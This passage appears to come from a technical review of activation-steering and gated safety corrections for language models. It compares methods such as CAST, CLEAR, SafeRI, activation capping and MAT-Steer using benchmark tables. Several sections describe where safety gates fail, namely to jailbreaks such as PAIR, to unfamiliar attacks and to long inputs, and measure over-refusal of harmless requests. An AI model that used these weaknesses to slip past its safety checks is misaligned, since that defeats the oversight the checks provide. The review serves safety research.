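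*Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) tested CAST on Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised refusals from 32.0% to 46.0% on toxic user prompts and from 12.2% to 63.9% on jailbreaks collected online. The paper's own method, which replaces the on-off gate with a small trained network, reached 93.0% and 78.9%. The network learns to output a strength near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. It also outputs a weight for each layer, but the training loss contains only the overall strength. The connections that produce the layer weights therefore receive no direct training signal, so it is doubtful that the network learns which layers to steer.

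### Gates that open for the wrong subject

Tests on harmful prompts alone can't show whether a detector also fires on harmless ones. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested several gates on harmful requests, safe questions that sound unsafe (XSTest) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). SafeSwitch, one of the methods compared, uses a trained probe to predict unsafe behaviour.

| Host | Correction | Harmful requests refused | XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
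|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93.5% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| | CAST | 97.9% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| | SafeSwitch | 99.6% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| | ALTSTEER | 92.3% | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 99.2% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| | CAST | 99.6% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| | SafeSwitch | 98.1% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| | ALTSTEER | 99.2% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

With CAST, both hosts lost almost all their ability to solve the mathematics problems. If the host's answer changes only when the gate opens, the gate must have opened for nearly every problem that Llama could solve. Kwon and colleagues had fitted the gate to separate harmful from harmless prompts and then tried it on mathematics, where many harmless questions fell on the harmful side of the threshold. SafeSwitch barely affected mathematics but made both hosts refuse far more safe questions. Latent Guard, which compares an input with typical harmful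 and harmless examples, instead missed many adversarial prompts.

CAST did much better in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, where it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's toxic output from 29.4% to 11.1% and left its MMLU score unchanged at about 74%. That comparison considered only settings that lowered MMLU by at most 3%, so it would have excluded a gate that misfired badly on MMLU questions. This selection may explain why the two papers' results differ. Both papers also promote methods that compete with CAST.

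ALTSTEER's gate measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's last hidden state and a refusal vector, and opens when the average over all layers is positive. Kwon and colleagues build the vector by subtracting the average state for harmful prompts that the host answers from the average for those it refuses. A positive average similarity therefore suggests that the host is already likely to refuse, so the gate may stay closed on the harmful requests that the host would answer.

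ALTSTEER did not increase the refusal rates in the table on either host, which fits this concern. Its main effect is to add explanations and safe suggestions to refusals. On the same harmful requests, the share of Llama's responses that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. However, across four sets of harmful requests, the share of responses that offered an alternative but also revealed harmful details rose from about 2% to 13%.

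Raising the threshold slightly, from 0 to 0.2, reduced the share of harmful inputs detected on Qwen from 80.6% to 1.0%. A gate that used only one layer opened for every input on Qwen, but on Llama it detected 90.4% of harmful inputs, and 74.3% of the inputs it opened for were harmful.

When harmful requests are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still fire mostly on harmless ones. On Llama, ALTSTEER's gate opened for 76.5% of harmful inputs, and 95.9% of the inputs it opened for were harmful. About 39% of the test inputs were harmful, which implies that the gate also opened for about 2% of harmless inputs. If only 1% of a deployed model's requests were harmful, the same error rates would mean that nearly three-quarters of the openings were for harmless requests.

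### Scaling a safety LoRA

A gate can also apply part of a correction when the detector is uncertain. *CLEAR* (2026) attaches a LoRA that steers the host towards refusals and safe guidance, and multiplies the LoRA's effect by a score g between 0 and 1. The host first processes the prompt with the LoRA off. A small network then computes g from hidden states in three layers, and g stays fixed for the entire response.

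The training data contains about 129,000 safe prompts and 133,000 harmful ones, including safe prompts that look like attacks. One loss pushes g towards 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for safe ones, with more weight on the misleading examples. A second loss compares pairs of prompts:

loss = max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_safe))

With a margin m of 0.7, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce no loss, while scores of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a loss of 0.5. The LoRA trains at the same time, but only on harmful prompts with safe responses.

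The table compares CLEAR with an always-on LoRA and with full fine-tuning, both trained on the same dataset. It reports harmful outputs on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and over-refusal on the safe questions in XSTest.

| Host | Version | Harmful outputs | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Host alone | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| | CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
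| | Always-on LoRA | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Host alone | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| | CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| | Always-on LoRA | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |

The gate clearly helped with mathematics. On Llama, CLEAR lost 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, while the always-on LoRA lost 8.3. But CLEAR had the lowest MMLU score of the four Llama versions, and on Gemma it doubled over-refusal, which the always-on LoRA slightly reduced. This may be because the always-on LoRA was also trained on safe prompts, while CLEAR's LoRA was trained only on harmful ones and had no examples of how to answer a safe prompt if the gate opened by mistake.

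The quality of the gate also matters. When the researchers trained the gate on Gemma with a simple classification loss, harmful outputs rose to 3.3%, over-refusal rose to 14.4%, and the GSM8K score fell to 36.9%, below that of the always-on LoRA.

Results on Qwen2.5 raise doubts about whether selectivity explains CLEAR's mild side effects. On the 0.5-billion-parameter version, harmful outputs fell from 22.5% to 0.25% and mathematics scores rose slightly, but the average gate score was only 0.09 higher for harmful prompts than for safe ones. The LoRA must therefore have acted almost as strongly on safe prompts, on average, and its effect on them may have been mild anyway. On the 7-billion-parameter version the gap was 0.24, so the gate was still far from being fully on for harmful prompts and off for safe ones. A test with the gate score fixed at its average for every prompt would show how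 much the gate contributes.

All these tests used single prompts. *CLEAR* acknowledges that unfamiliar jailbreaks could receive low scores and bypass the LoRA entirely.

### Deciding at every token

A gate that reads only the prompt can't detect whether the host is about to refuse or comply. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in models that process both images and text. Its detector reads the final hidden state at each step and estimates the probability that the response is about to become unsafe. If the probability exceeds 0.8, a LoRA in the middle five layers switches on for the next eight tokens.

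The correction starts one token late, because the host has already computed the current token's logits when the detector reads the state. If the detector fires at token 20, the host generates that token without correction and the LoRA acts on tokens 21 to 28. If the detector fires again at token 25, the LoRA stays on through token 33.

To train the module, Ma and colleagues took unsafe answers from SPA-VL, a public safety dataset, and used several language models to find where each answer became unsafe. They cut each answer off at that point and had a stronger model write a short transition, such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe continuation. They trained the detector to recognize the state just before the unsafe part, and then trained the LoRA to produce the transition and continuation. The choice of cutoff point is partly a matter of judgement, since an answer can become harmful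 gradually.

In the table, the XSTest score counts both safe questions answered and unsafe ones refused. The general score averages three tests of image understanding and reasoning.

| Host | Version | Unsafe answers (SPA-VL) | XSTest | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Host alone | 4.5% | 90.5% | 67.9 |
| | SafeRI | 0.8% | 90.5% | 67.6 |
| | Always-on LoRA | 0.0% | 81.3% | 60.4 |
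| Qwen3.5-4B | Host alone | 3.4% | 90.2% | 66.3 |
| | SafeRI | 0.8% | 89.0% | 64.9 |
| | Always-on LoRA | 0.0% | 79.8% | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Host alone | 3.0% | 87.8% | 61.1 |
| | SafeRI | 1.9% | 89.5% | 62.2 |
| | Always-on LoRA | 0.0% | 69.3% | 44.8 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | Host alone | 10.9% | 89.6% | 59.5 |
| | SafeRI | 7.9% | 85.5% | 58.9 |
| | Always-on LoRA | 4.5% | 81.1% | 54.8 |

This is a cleaner test of gating than CLEAR's, because the always-on version uses the same LoRA. The gate prevented most of the loss in general ability that the LoRA causes when it is always on, but it also allowed some unsafe answers that the always-on version prevented. The combined XSTest score doesn't include a separate over-refusal rate. The averages also hide changes on individual tests, such as on Qwen3.5-2B, where the score on one general test rose by 9 points and the score on another fell by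 almost 5.

Ma and colleagues also tested the detector on pairs of safe and unsafe partial answers to the same question. It flagged 92.0% of the unsafe answers, and 88.5% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Because the two groups were the same size, it must also have flagged about 12% of the safe answers. The detector therefore responds to the answer and not only to the question, but it raises many false alarms on this kind of text.

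The choice of threshold makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data, because Ma and colleagues compared thresholds on five of the eight benchmarks in their main evaluation. A threshold of 0.8 raised the average of those five by 1.46 points over the host alone, while 0.7 lowered it by 0.45. Extending the correction from eight to 12 tokens should make SafeRI behave more like the always-on LoRA, but the average safety score fell back to the host's level.

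SafeRI did little against PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. The attack's success rate was roughly 20% after one attempt and 25% after ten, and SafeRI changed these rates by no more than about one percentage point.

### Gating over a whole response

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing which tokens to steer when the system may change only a fixed share of them. They kept the steering vector and its strength the same across rules.

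Their simpler rule, CFP, steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the desired behaviour. The other rule, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It calculates the error e, which is how far the current alignment falls short of a target, and a running average ē:

ē_new = (1 − β)·ē_old + β·e

probability of steering = p₀ + κ_p·e + κ_i·ē_new

β sets how quickly older errors fade, p₀ is a baseline, and κ_p and κ_i weight the current and accumulated errors. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, p₀ = 0.2, κ_p = 0.1 and κ_i = 0.3, a first error of 1 gives a probability of 0.45. The probability then rises to about 0.53 if the next error is also 1 and falls to about 0.28 if it is 0, so a long drift gets more correction than a brief lapse.

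Such feedback could overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues proved that the feedback remains stable for certain settings if steering a token changes the next token's alignment linearly. Their proof does not cover the full language model, and even in the linear case CLABS generally leaves a small gap from the target.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two rules changed toxicity and emotional tone more than steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens did. When the fewest tokens were steered, the rules' effect was two to three times that of random choice. Steering about half the tokens with CLABS produced 89–92% of the emotional shift from steering all of them.

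CLABS also did less damage to the text. When Gemma answered ordinary instructions, steering every token with a vector against toxicity raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, from 23.0 to 41.2. With a budget of half the tokens, perplexity was 23.9 when CLABS chose which tokens to steer and 30.2 when they were chosen at random. The experiments did not measure over-refusal. A fixed budget can't replace a harm detector because it makes the system steer some tokens even in harmless responses.

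### Keeping activations within a range

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), from Anthropic's research on model personas, describes a correction called activation capping. The axis v is a direction in the hidden states associated with a model's usual assistant character. If v has length 1, capping applies

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)·v

where h·v measures how far the state extends along the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. With τ = 2, a state at 5 stays unchanged, while a state at 0.5 moves up by 1.5. The formula thus contains its own gate, and the correction grows with the distance below the limit.

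The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of measurements from 912,000 samples in which models acted as the default assistant or as other characters. They had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects, and used layers 46 to 53 in Qwen3-32B.

The chosen limit is also close to the average measurement for ordinary assistant responses. If the measurements are spread fairly evenly around that average, about half fall below the limit, so capping would often adjust normal behaviour too, though mostly by small amounts.

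*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English do not transfer to other languages. If the model's usual activations in another language fall below the English threshold, capping corrects ordinary responses as if the model had left its normal role.

### Detectors in production

A developer can also deploy a detector without a correction that writes to the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes in Gemini 2.5 Flash that identify prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and presents them as a way to detect misuse in production. These probes don't steer the model, so a false alarm does not by itself change the answer, and the developer can decide separately whether to block or regenerate it.

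Probes need little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations they use. Making them reliable on inputs unlike their training data is harder. Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and that training on long texts to get similar results cost more than ten times as much. It also only partly solved the problems posed by jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. A correction module gated by such a probe would have the same weaknesses, and false alarms would immediately change the model's answer.

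## Experiments on adjusting and combining corrections

An operator who adjusts the strength of a correction needs each increase to produce more of the intended behaviour, without long flat stretches or sudden jumps. This should hold for every input, not only on average. When a model has several corrections, adjusting one should not change the behaviour that the others control.

An adjustable correction can work well on average but have the opposite of its intended effect on some questions. Suppose that raising its setting from 0 to 1 increases the logit of the desired answer, relative to the undesired one, by 3 for one question and lowers it by 1 for another. The average change is +1, despite the drop on the second question.

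### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers on steering vectors mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about traits such as openness to correction. For each set, they made a steering vector from the average difference in activations between the options with and without the trait. They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

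score = logit(option with the trait) − logit(other option)

An input's "steerability" is the slope of a straight line fitted to its seven scores. If the score rises from −1 at strength −1 to 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the host away from the trait.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For every behaviour, some inputs had a negative slope, meaning that the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction. In several sets, this happened for almost half the inputs. The answer format explains part of this. The training examples assigned the trait to A and B equally often, yet some vectors worked better when the desired option was A and others when it was B. Most vectors also pushed more easily towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained much of the variation between inputs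 in some sets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

Tan and colleagues also took vectors made from plain prompts and tested them on prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that had worked before usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered host behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because operators often want a vector to produce behaviour that the host doesn't normally show.

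Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later studied why steering vectors are unreliable, using 36 sets of the same kind and again Llama-2-7B-Chat. One useful predictor of higher reliability was close agreement in direction between the individual training differences and their average. For example, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) average to (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that average. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.24 with it, so the vector represents neither example well.

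A vector was also more reliable when examples with and without the trait lay far apart along it, relative to their spread. An operator can calculate both measures before using a vector. Braun tried seven ways of wording the training prompts, which produced vectors with different directions but similar overall success. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. The thesis helps explain the failures, but it used one of the earlier hosts, so it doesn't show how common they are in newer models.

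*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", but they barely respond to the vector rather than moving in the wrong direction, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier "almost half". For four of five target datasets, the most accurate vector came from a different dataset, so a vector's name may be a poor guide to what it controls.

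### Uneven responses to strength

A single slope can also misrepresent how an input responds, because a vector's effect can level off as its strength increases, as in Wolf and colleagues' alignment formula. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects a proportional, linear response based on its own measurements. It instead compares the strengths different settings need to produce the same effect, which still works when a score approaches its ceiling.

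*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three kinds of response to steering vectors in one 35-billion-parameter model. The effects of the autonomy and deference vectors grew steadily, then collapsed at high strength. The vector for eagerness to use tools worsened performance at middle strengths, then pushed the model into a different stable pattern of behaviour. The persistence and risk calibration vectors made the model ask the user fewer questions but did not lead it to do anything else instead.

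The paper argues that how strongly a vector can be applied before the model collapses depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. In its example, the model collapsed with the deference vector at a multiplier of 3 but not with the autonomy vector at the same multiplier. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of direction from that of size.

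### Mixing the logits of two paths

Another design adjusts the strength of a correction by mixing two complete sets of logits. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) added a trainable layer before the host's first layer. The new layer starts as a copy of the first layer, but with the final matrices of its attention block and MLP set to zero. Before training, both parts therefore add nothing to the residual stream, and the layer passes its input through unchanged. They trained only this layer, using DPO.

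During generation, the input follows two parallel paths. One goes through the new layer and then the host, while the other goes through the host alone. The system combines their results only at the end:

mixed logits = λ·(logits with the new layer) + (1 − λ)·(logits without it)

At λ = 0 the host behaves as before, and at λ = 1 the new layer has its full trained effect. Larger values amplify that effect beyond what it learned in training. The formula has a basis in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where λ = 2 approximates training with half the penalty. The result is approximate because the exact formula applies weights to whole responses, while the mixture works one token at a time.

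The text can change suddenly even when the mixture changes smoothly. If "Yes" scores 1 point higher than "No" without the new layer and 2 points lower with it, its lead in a mixture that gives the new layer weight λ is 1 − 3λ. A system that always picks the highest-scoring token switches from "Yes" to "No" at λ = 1/3.

The table shows results for two of the four hosts. Arena-Hard is the share of difficult requests on which a judge model preferred the response over a reference answer. The last column is the score out of 10 for the second turn of a conversation.

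| λ | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 57.0% | 8.3% | 82.2% | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 60.1% | 30.5% | 77.8% | 7.53 |
| 1 | 24.4% | 60.7% | 45.1% | 72.7% | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 29.8% | 57.9% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 5.94 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 65.5% | 5.58 |

As λ increased, the Arena-Hard score rose at every step on Llama and levelled off only at the highest values on Qwen. But this also lowered Qwen's mathematics score by almost 17 percentage points. TruthfulQA scores rose to about 61% on both models.

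Some of the gains at high settings may reflect longer answers. When λ rose from 1 to 2 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a judge model, barely changed (10.5% to 10.4%), but the length-corrected win rate fell from 9.1% to 7.2%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in second-turn scores to training data that contained only single-turn conversations. After they trained the host for an extra epoch on multi-turn conversations, it scored 7.06 in the second turn at λ = 2. An operator can also change λ between turns. With λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second, the original version scored 7.71, compared with 5.58 when λ stayed at 2.

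In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the same layer to control how long a model reasons before it answers. They trained it on short solutions to mathematics problems and attached it to two reasoning models from DeepSeek. Raising λ shortened the reasoning, but most of the change came around λ = 0.5. Negative values pushed the 7-billion-parameter model away from short solutions and raised its accuracy on three tests by nearly 4% on average.

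The point where the two paths merge affects both the model's output and its memory use. Zhu and colleagues report that merging the hidden states in early layers often made the model repeat "!!!!!". They don't give a failure rate or test the cause. One plausible explanation is that averaging two hidden states can produce a state unlike any that the later layers handled in training. Merging the logits avoids this problem because no layers remain, but both paths must then run through the whole host model, which doubles the memory needed for stored attention results.

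### Training at intermediate levels

Most steering methods learn from examples that either show a behaviour or don't, so nothing in their training defines a setting of one half. *DIAL* (2026) addresses this by training one adapter at many levels of adherence to a written instruction. Its training target mixes the host's own token probabilities with and without the instruction in the prompt:

target ∝ p_without^(1 − α) · p_with^α

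Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the instruction raises the probability of one from 10% to 40%. The target probability for that token is 21% at α = 0.5, 40% at α = 1 and 80% at α = 2. Computing these targets requires running the host twice for each token, so the adapter learns to reproduce them in a single run.

For every token, the adapter computes a new direction and threshold from the instruction, the current hidden state and the 16 most recent edited states. It applies activation capping at one layer, moving the hidden state along that direction only if the state falls below the threshold. It also learns how much of the resulting change in the state's length to keep. The setting α affects the threshold and the length but not the direction. In training, the steered host generates responses at levels between 0.5 and 2, and the loss penalises differences between its token probabilities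 and the target for each level.

On Gemma-2-9B, the researchers tested 100 concepts that were not in the training data and scored from 0 to 2 how strongly each response expressed the concept. The average score rose smoothly from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2. With FLAS, a competing method, the average varied by only 0.66, but its setting is the running time of a different process, so equal values of the two settings do not mean equal strengths. Telling the host in the prompt how closely to follow the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2, did not give fine control.

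However, α is not well calibrated. The adapter is designed to match an ordinary prompt at α = 1, but it needed α = 1.5 to reach the prompt's concept score. On seven new personas, such as a humorous one, Gemma scored 76.4 out of 100 with the adapter at α = 1 and 91.4 at α = 2, compared with 92.5 with an ordinary prompt.

Raising the steering strength α had a less consistent effect on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow instructions such as "Respond in JSON". Gemma's success rate rose from 19.0% to 53.8% as α went from 0.5 to 2, but on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B the rate fell slightly between 1.5 and 2. When the instruction was also in the prompt, raising α sometimes lowered the success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 78.0% at α = 0.5 and 71.2% at α = 2, compared with 73.6% for the prompt alone. On Qwen, strong steering improved compliance with instructions about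 particular words or positions but reduced it for instructions about the whole response, such as its length.

These curves are again averages, so they don't show that each response moves the right way as α rises. Each IFEval check is also pass or fail and can't detect partial adherence. *DIAL* acknowledges that high levels can make responses less coherent.

### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built named dials into a model during training. Its Steerling-8B is therefore not a finished host with a module added later, but its controls work in a similar way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a component just before the unembedding that splits each hidden state into three parts:

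h = k + u + ε

The part k combines more than 33,000 named concepts. For each one, the model computes an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the concept's learned direction. The part u does the same for unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. An automatic annotator labeled the training text with concepts.

Because the unembedding is linear, an operator can calculate how much each concept adds to a token's logit. If a concept adds 0.9, setting its activation to zero multiplies the token's odds by e^(−0.9), or about 0.41, relative to a token that the concept doesn't affect. Changing a concept's activation while holding the other parts fixed amounts to adding a steering vector just before the unembedding, except that this vector has a name and was used in the model's training.

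Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that combining two changes reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. The company sampled prompts from the WildGuard dataset about subjects such as weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. It suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied the pattern of concept activations from the reply "I cannot help with that" onto harmful prompts.

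The starting rate was high because the model was a base model, with no training to refuse such requests. Guide Labs compares the result with fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but it fine-tuned a Llama model, not Steerling. The post gives no results for harmless prompts, which a copied refusal pattern could easily block too. An operator would need a detector to decide when to apply the pattern.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the named concepts could correct medical errors. The researchers gave Steerling 400 patient cases and asked it which ones needed urgent attention. It missed 85 of the 132 hazards in the cases written by physicians. The researchers then set the 20 concepts most relevant to each type of hazard to five different levels.

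Surprisingly, switching the hazard concepts off gave the best result, correcting 17 of the 85 misses but losing 25 of the 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections. The corrections did not outnumber the losses at any level. Basu and colleagues point out that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, which suggests that the named concepts contributed little to the model's answers.

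That explanation makes the large number of lost detections puzzling, since reducing an activation from 0.01 to zero should change very little. Random sampling may account for most of them. In the Steerling tests, the model appears to have picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, while in the paper's later steering tests, Qwen always picked the most probable token. Steerling detected 36% of these hazards without steering. If each case had a fresh 36% chance of detection on every rerun, a rerun would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the detections. Turning off random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the detections. The test therefore gives no evidence that adjusting the concepts controlled performance on this task, but it also can't show that steering caused the losses. A second run without steering would help separate the effects of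 steering from those of random sampling.

Steerling was also a poor choice for this test because it barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, which left the dial little to amplify. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Refusing is an easier behavior to target, since one short reply can serve for almost any harmful request.

### Several corrections at once

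The simplest way to combine steering vectors is to add them, but the result is hard to control. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that vectors for different traits have different lengths, so the longest can dominate the sum, and which one is longest changes from layer to layer. Adding works better when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that vectors controlling language, conciseness and susceptibility to jailbreaks were nearly perpendicular and could be combined without one overwriting another.

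MAT-Steer, a method from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trains the vectors together and gives each its own gate:

h′ = h + G₁(h)·θ₁ + G₂(h)·θ₂ + …

Each θ is the vector for one attribute, such as truthfulness, and a small probe sets its gate G at every token. The main training loss makes steered activations from bad answers resemble activations from good ones. Additional terms keep the gates nearly closed on good answers, favor applying few vectors to each token, and push the vectors towards right angles with one another. After steering, the system rescales the hidden state to its original length.

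This rescaling makes corrections affect each other even when their vectors are perpendicular. Suppose the hidden state is (0, 0, 5) and the two corrections are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0). With only the first correction on, the rescaled state is about (3.5, 0, 3.5). With both on, it is about (2.9, 2.9, 2.9), so the second correction weakens the first by 18%.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and social bias (BBQ). LITO was the strongest rival steering method on two of the three tests.

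| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| ITI | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| LITO | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

MAT-Steer improved all three attributes at once, which is good evidence that they need not conflict. The component that made the largest difference was the term that limits how many vectors act on a token, so choosing where to intervene may matter more than keeping the vectors perpendicular.

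These scores don't show that each correction's strength can be adjusted independently, because all the corrections were on together. Testing this would require changing one strength at a time and measuring every attribute at each setting. The results for free text have a similar weakness. GPT-4 scored five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and MAT-Steer had a higher average score than LITO in 55.8% of comparisons. Because the scores were averaged, a gain in verbosity could offset a loss in correctness.

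Some attributes may be too closely related to separate without a large loss of helpfulness. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between activations along its vectors for coordination and power. The method converts the activations into independent coordinates before changing them. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.87, a change that moves the state along one without affecting its measurement on the other must be 1/√(1 − 0.87²) times, or about twice, as long as a change that ignores the other vector. If helpfulness falls with the square of the strength, as Wolf and colleagues estimated, this separation would roughly quadruple the loss of helpfulness.

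## Comparisons with training, prompting and text filters

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by writing a better prompt, retraining the model or filtering its answers. A correction module is worth adding only if it does something better than these alternatives, and few papers check this. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and rarely with fine-tuning.

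A method can win a comparison because its rivals are weak. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features with only a few active at once. Vectors made from average differences in activations beat the autoencoder vectors in 58.7% of comparisons, while prompting beat the autoencoder vectors in 94.5%. Without the prompting result, the average-difference vectors could have looked like a success.

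### AxBench

The AxBench task is to make a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a list of autoencoder features and gave most methods 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. They applied the methods to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a special instruction for each concept.

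A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer without the concept scores 0, although an ordinary average would give it 1.33. An equally fluent and relevant answer that partially mentions the concept scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

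The table shows average scores on the concepts taken from layer 20 of each host. For the steering vectors, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
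| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Average difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting works best, followed by fine-tuning, with steering far behind. This ranking depends partly on how they classify the methods. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is a correction module because it leaves the host's weights frozen and learns a low-rank change to the hidden states. On the smaller host it nearly matched prompting. The results divide more clearly between changes trained to produce the desired text, such as LoReFT and ReFT-r1 (a single trained direction), and directions taken from statistics of the activations. One exception is a plain steering vector, which was trained on the same text but scored almost zero.

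Internal methods did much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an example with the concept scores higher than one without it. Linear probes reached 0.940 and average differences 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 for a model prompted to act as a judge. Yet the probe directions were among the worst for steering. This agrees with the TruthfulQA and TriviaQA experiments, in which directions that separated right answers from wrong ones often failed to correct anything.

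Later work suggests that some of the low scores came from poorly chosen vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name the autoencoder features, and came close to the LoRA score on AxBench. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only the activations used to build the intervention, which substantially altered its success on three models. The best activations came from moments when the model was about to produce the target behaviour. The AxBench vectors were averaged over all tokens in the examples, which may have diluted them.

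### Imitating a prompt

If prompting works so well, a module might learn from how a prompt changes the host's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write responses under a prompt that asked for a trait, then ran the same responses through the model without that prompt. The difference in activations shows what the prompt contributed at each token. This contribution was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, unlike a constant steering vector.

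Their module copies this pattern with a fixed direction z and a strength that depends on the hidden state:

h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

Training adjusts w, b and z to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones. For their own persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte kept only responses in which the prompt had worked, so the module could in principle become more reliable than the prompt it imitates. The version that acts at every layer scored 0.871 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 with Gemma-2-9B, above prompting on both. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but with Gemma-2-2B they were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

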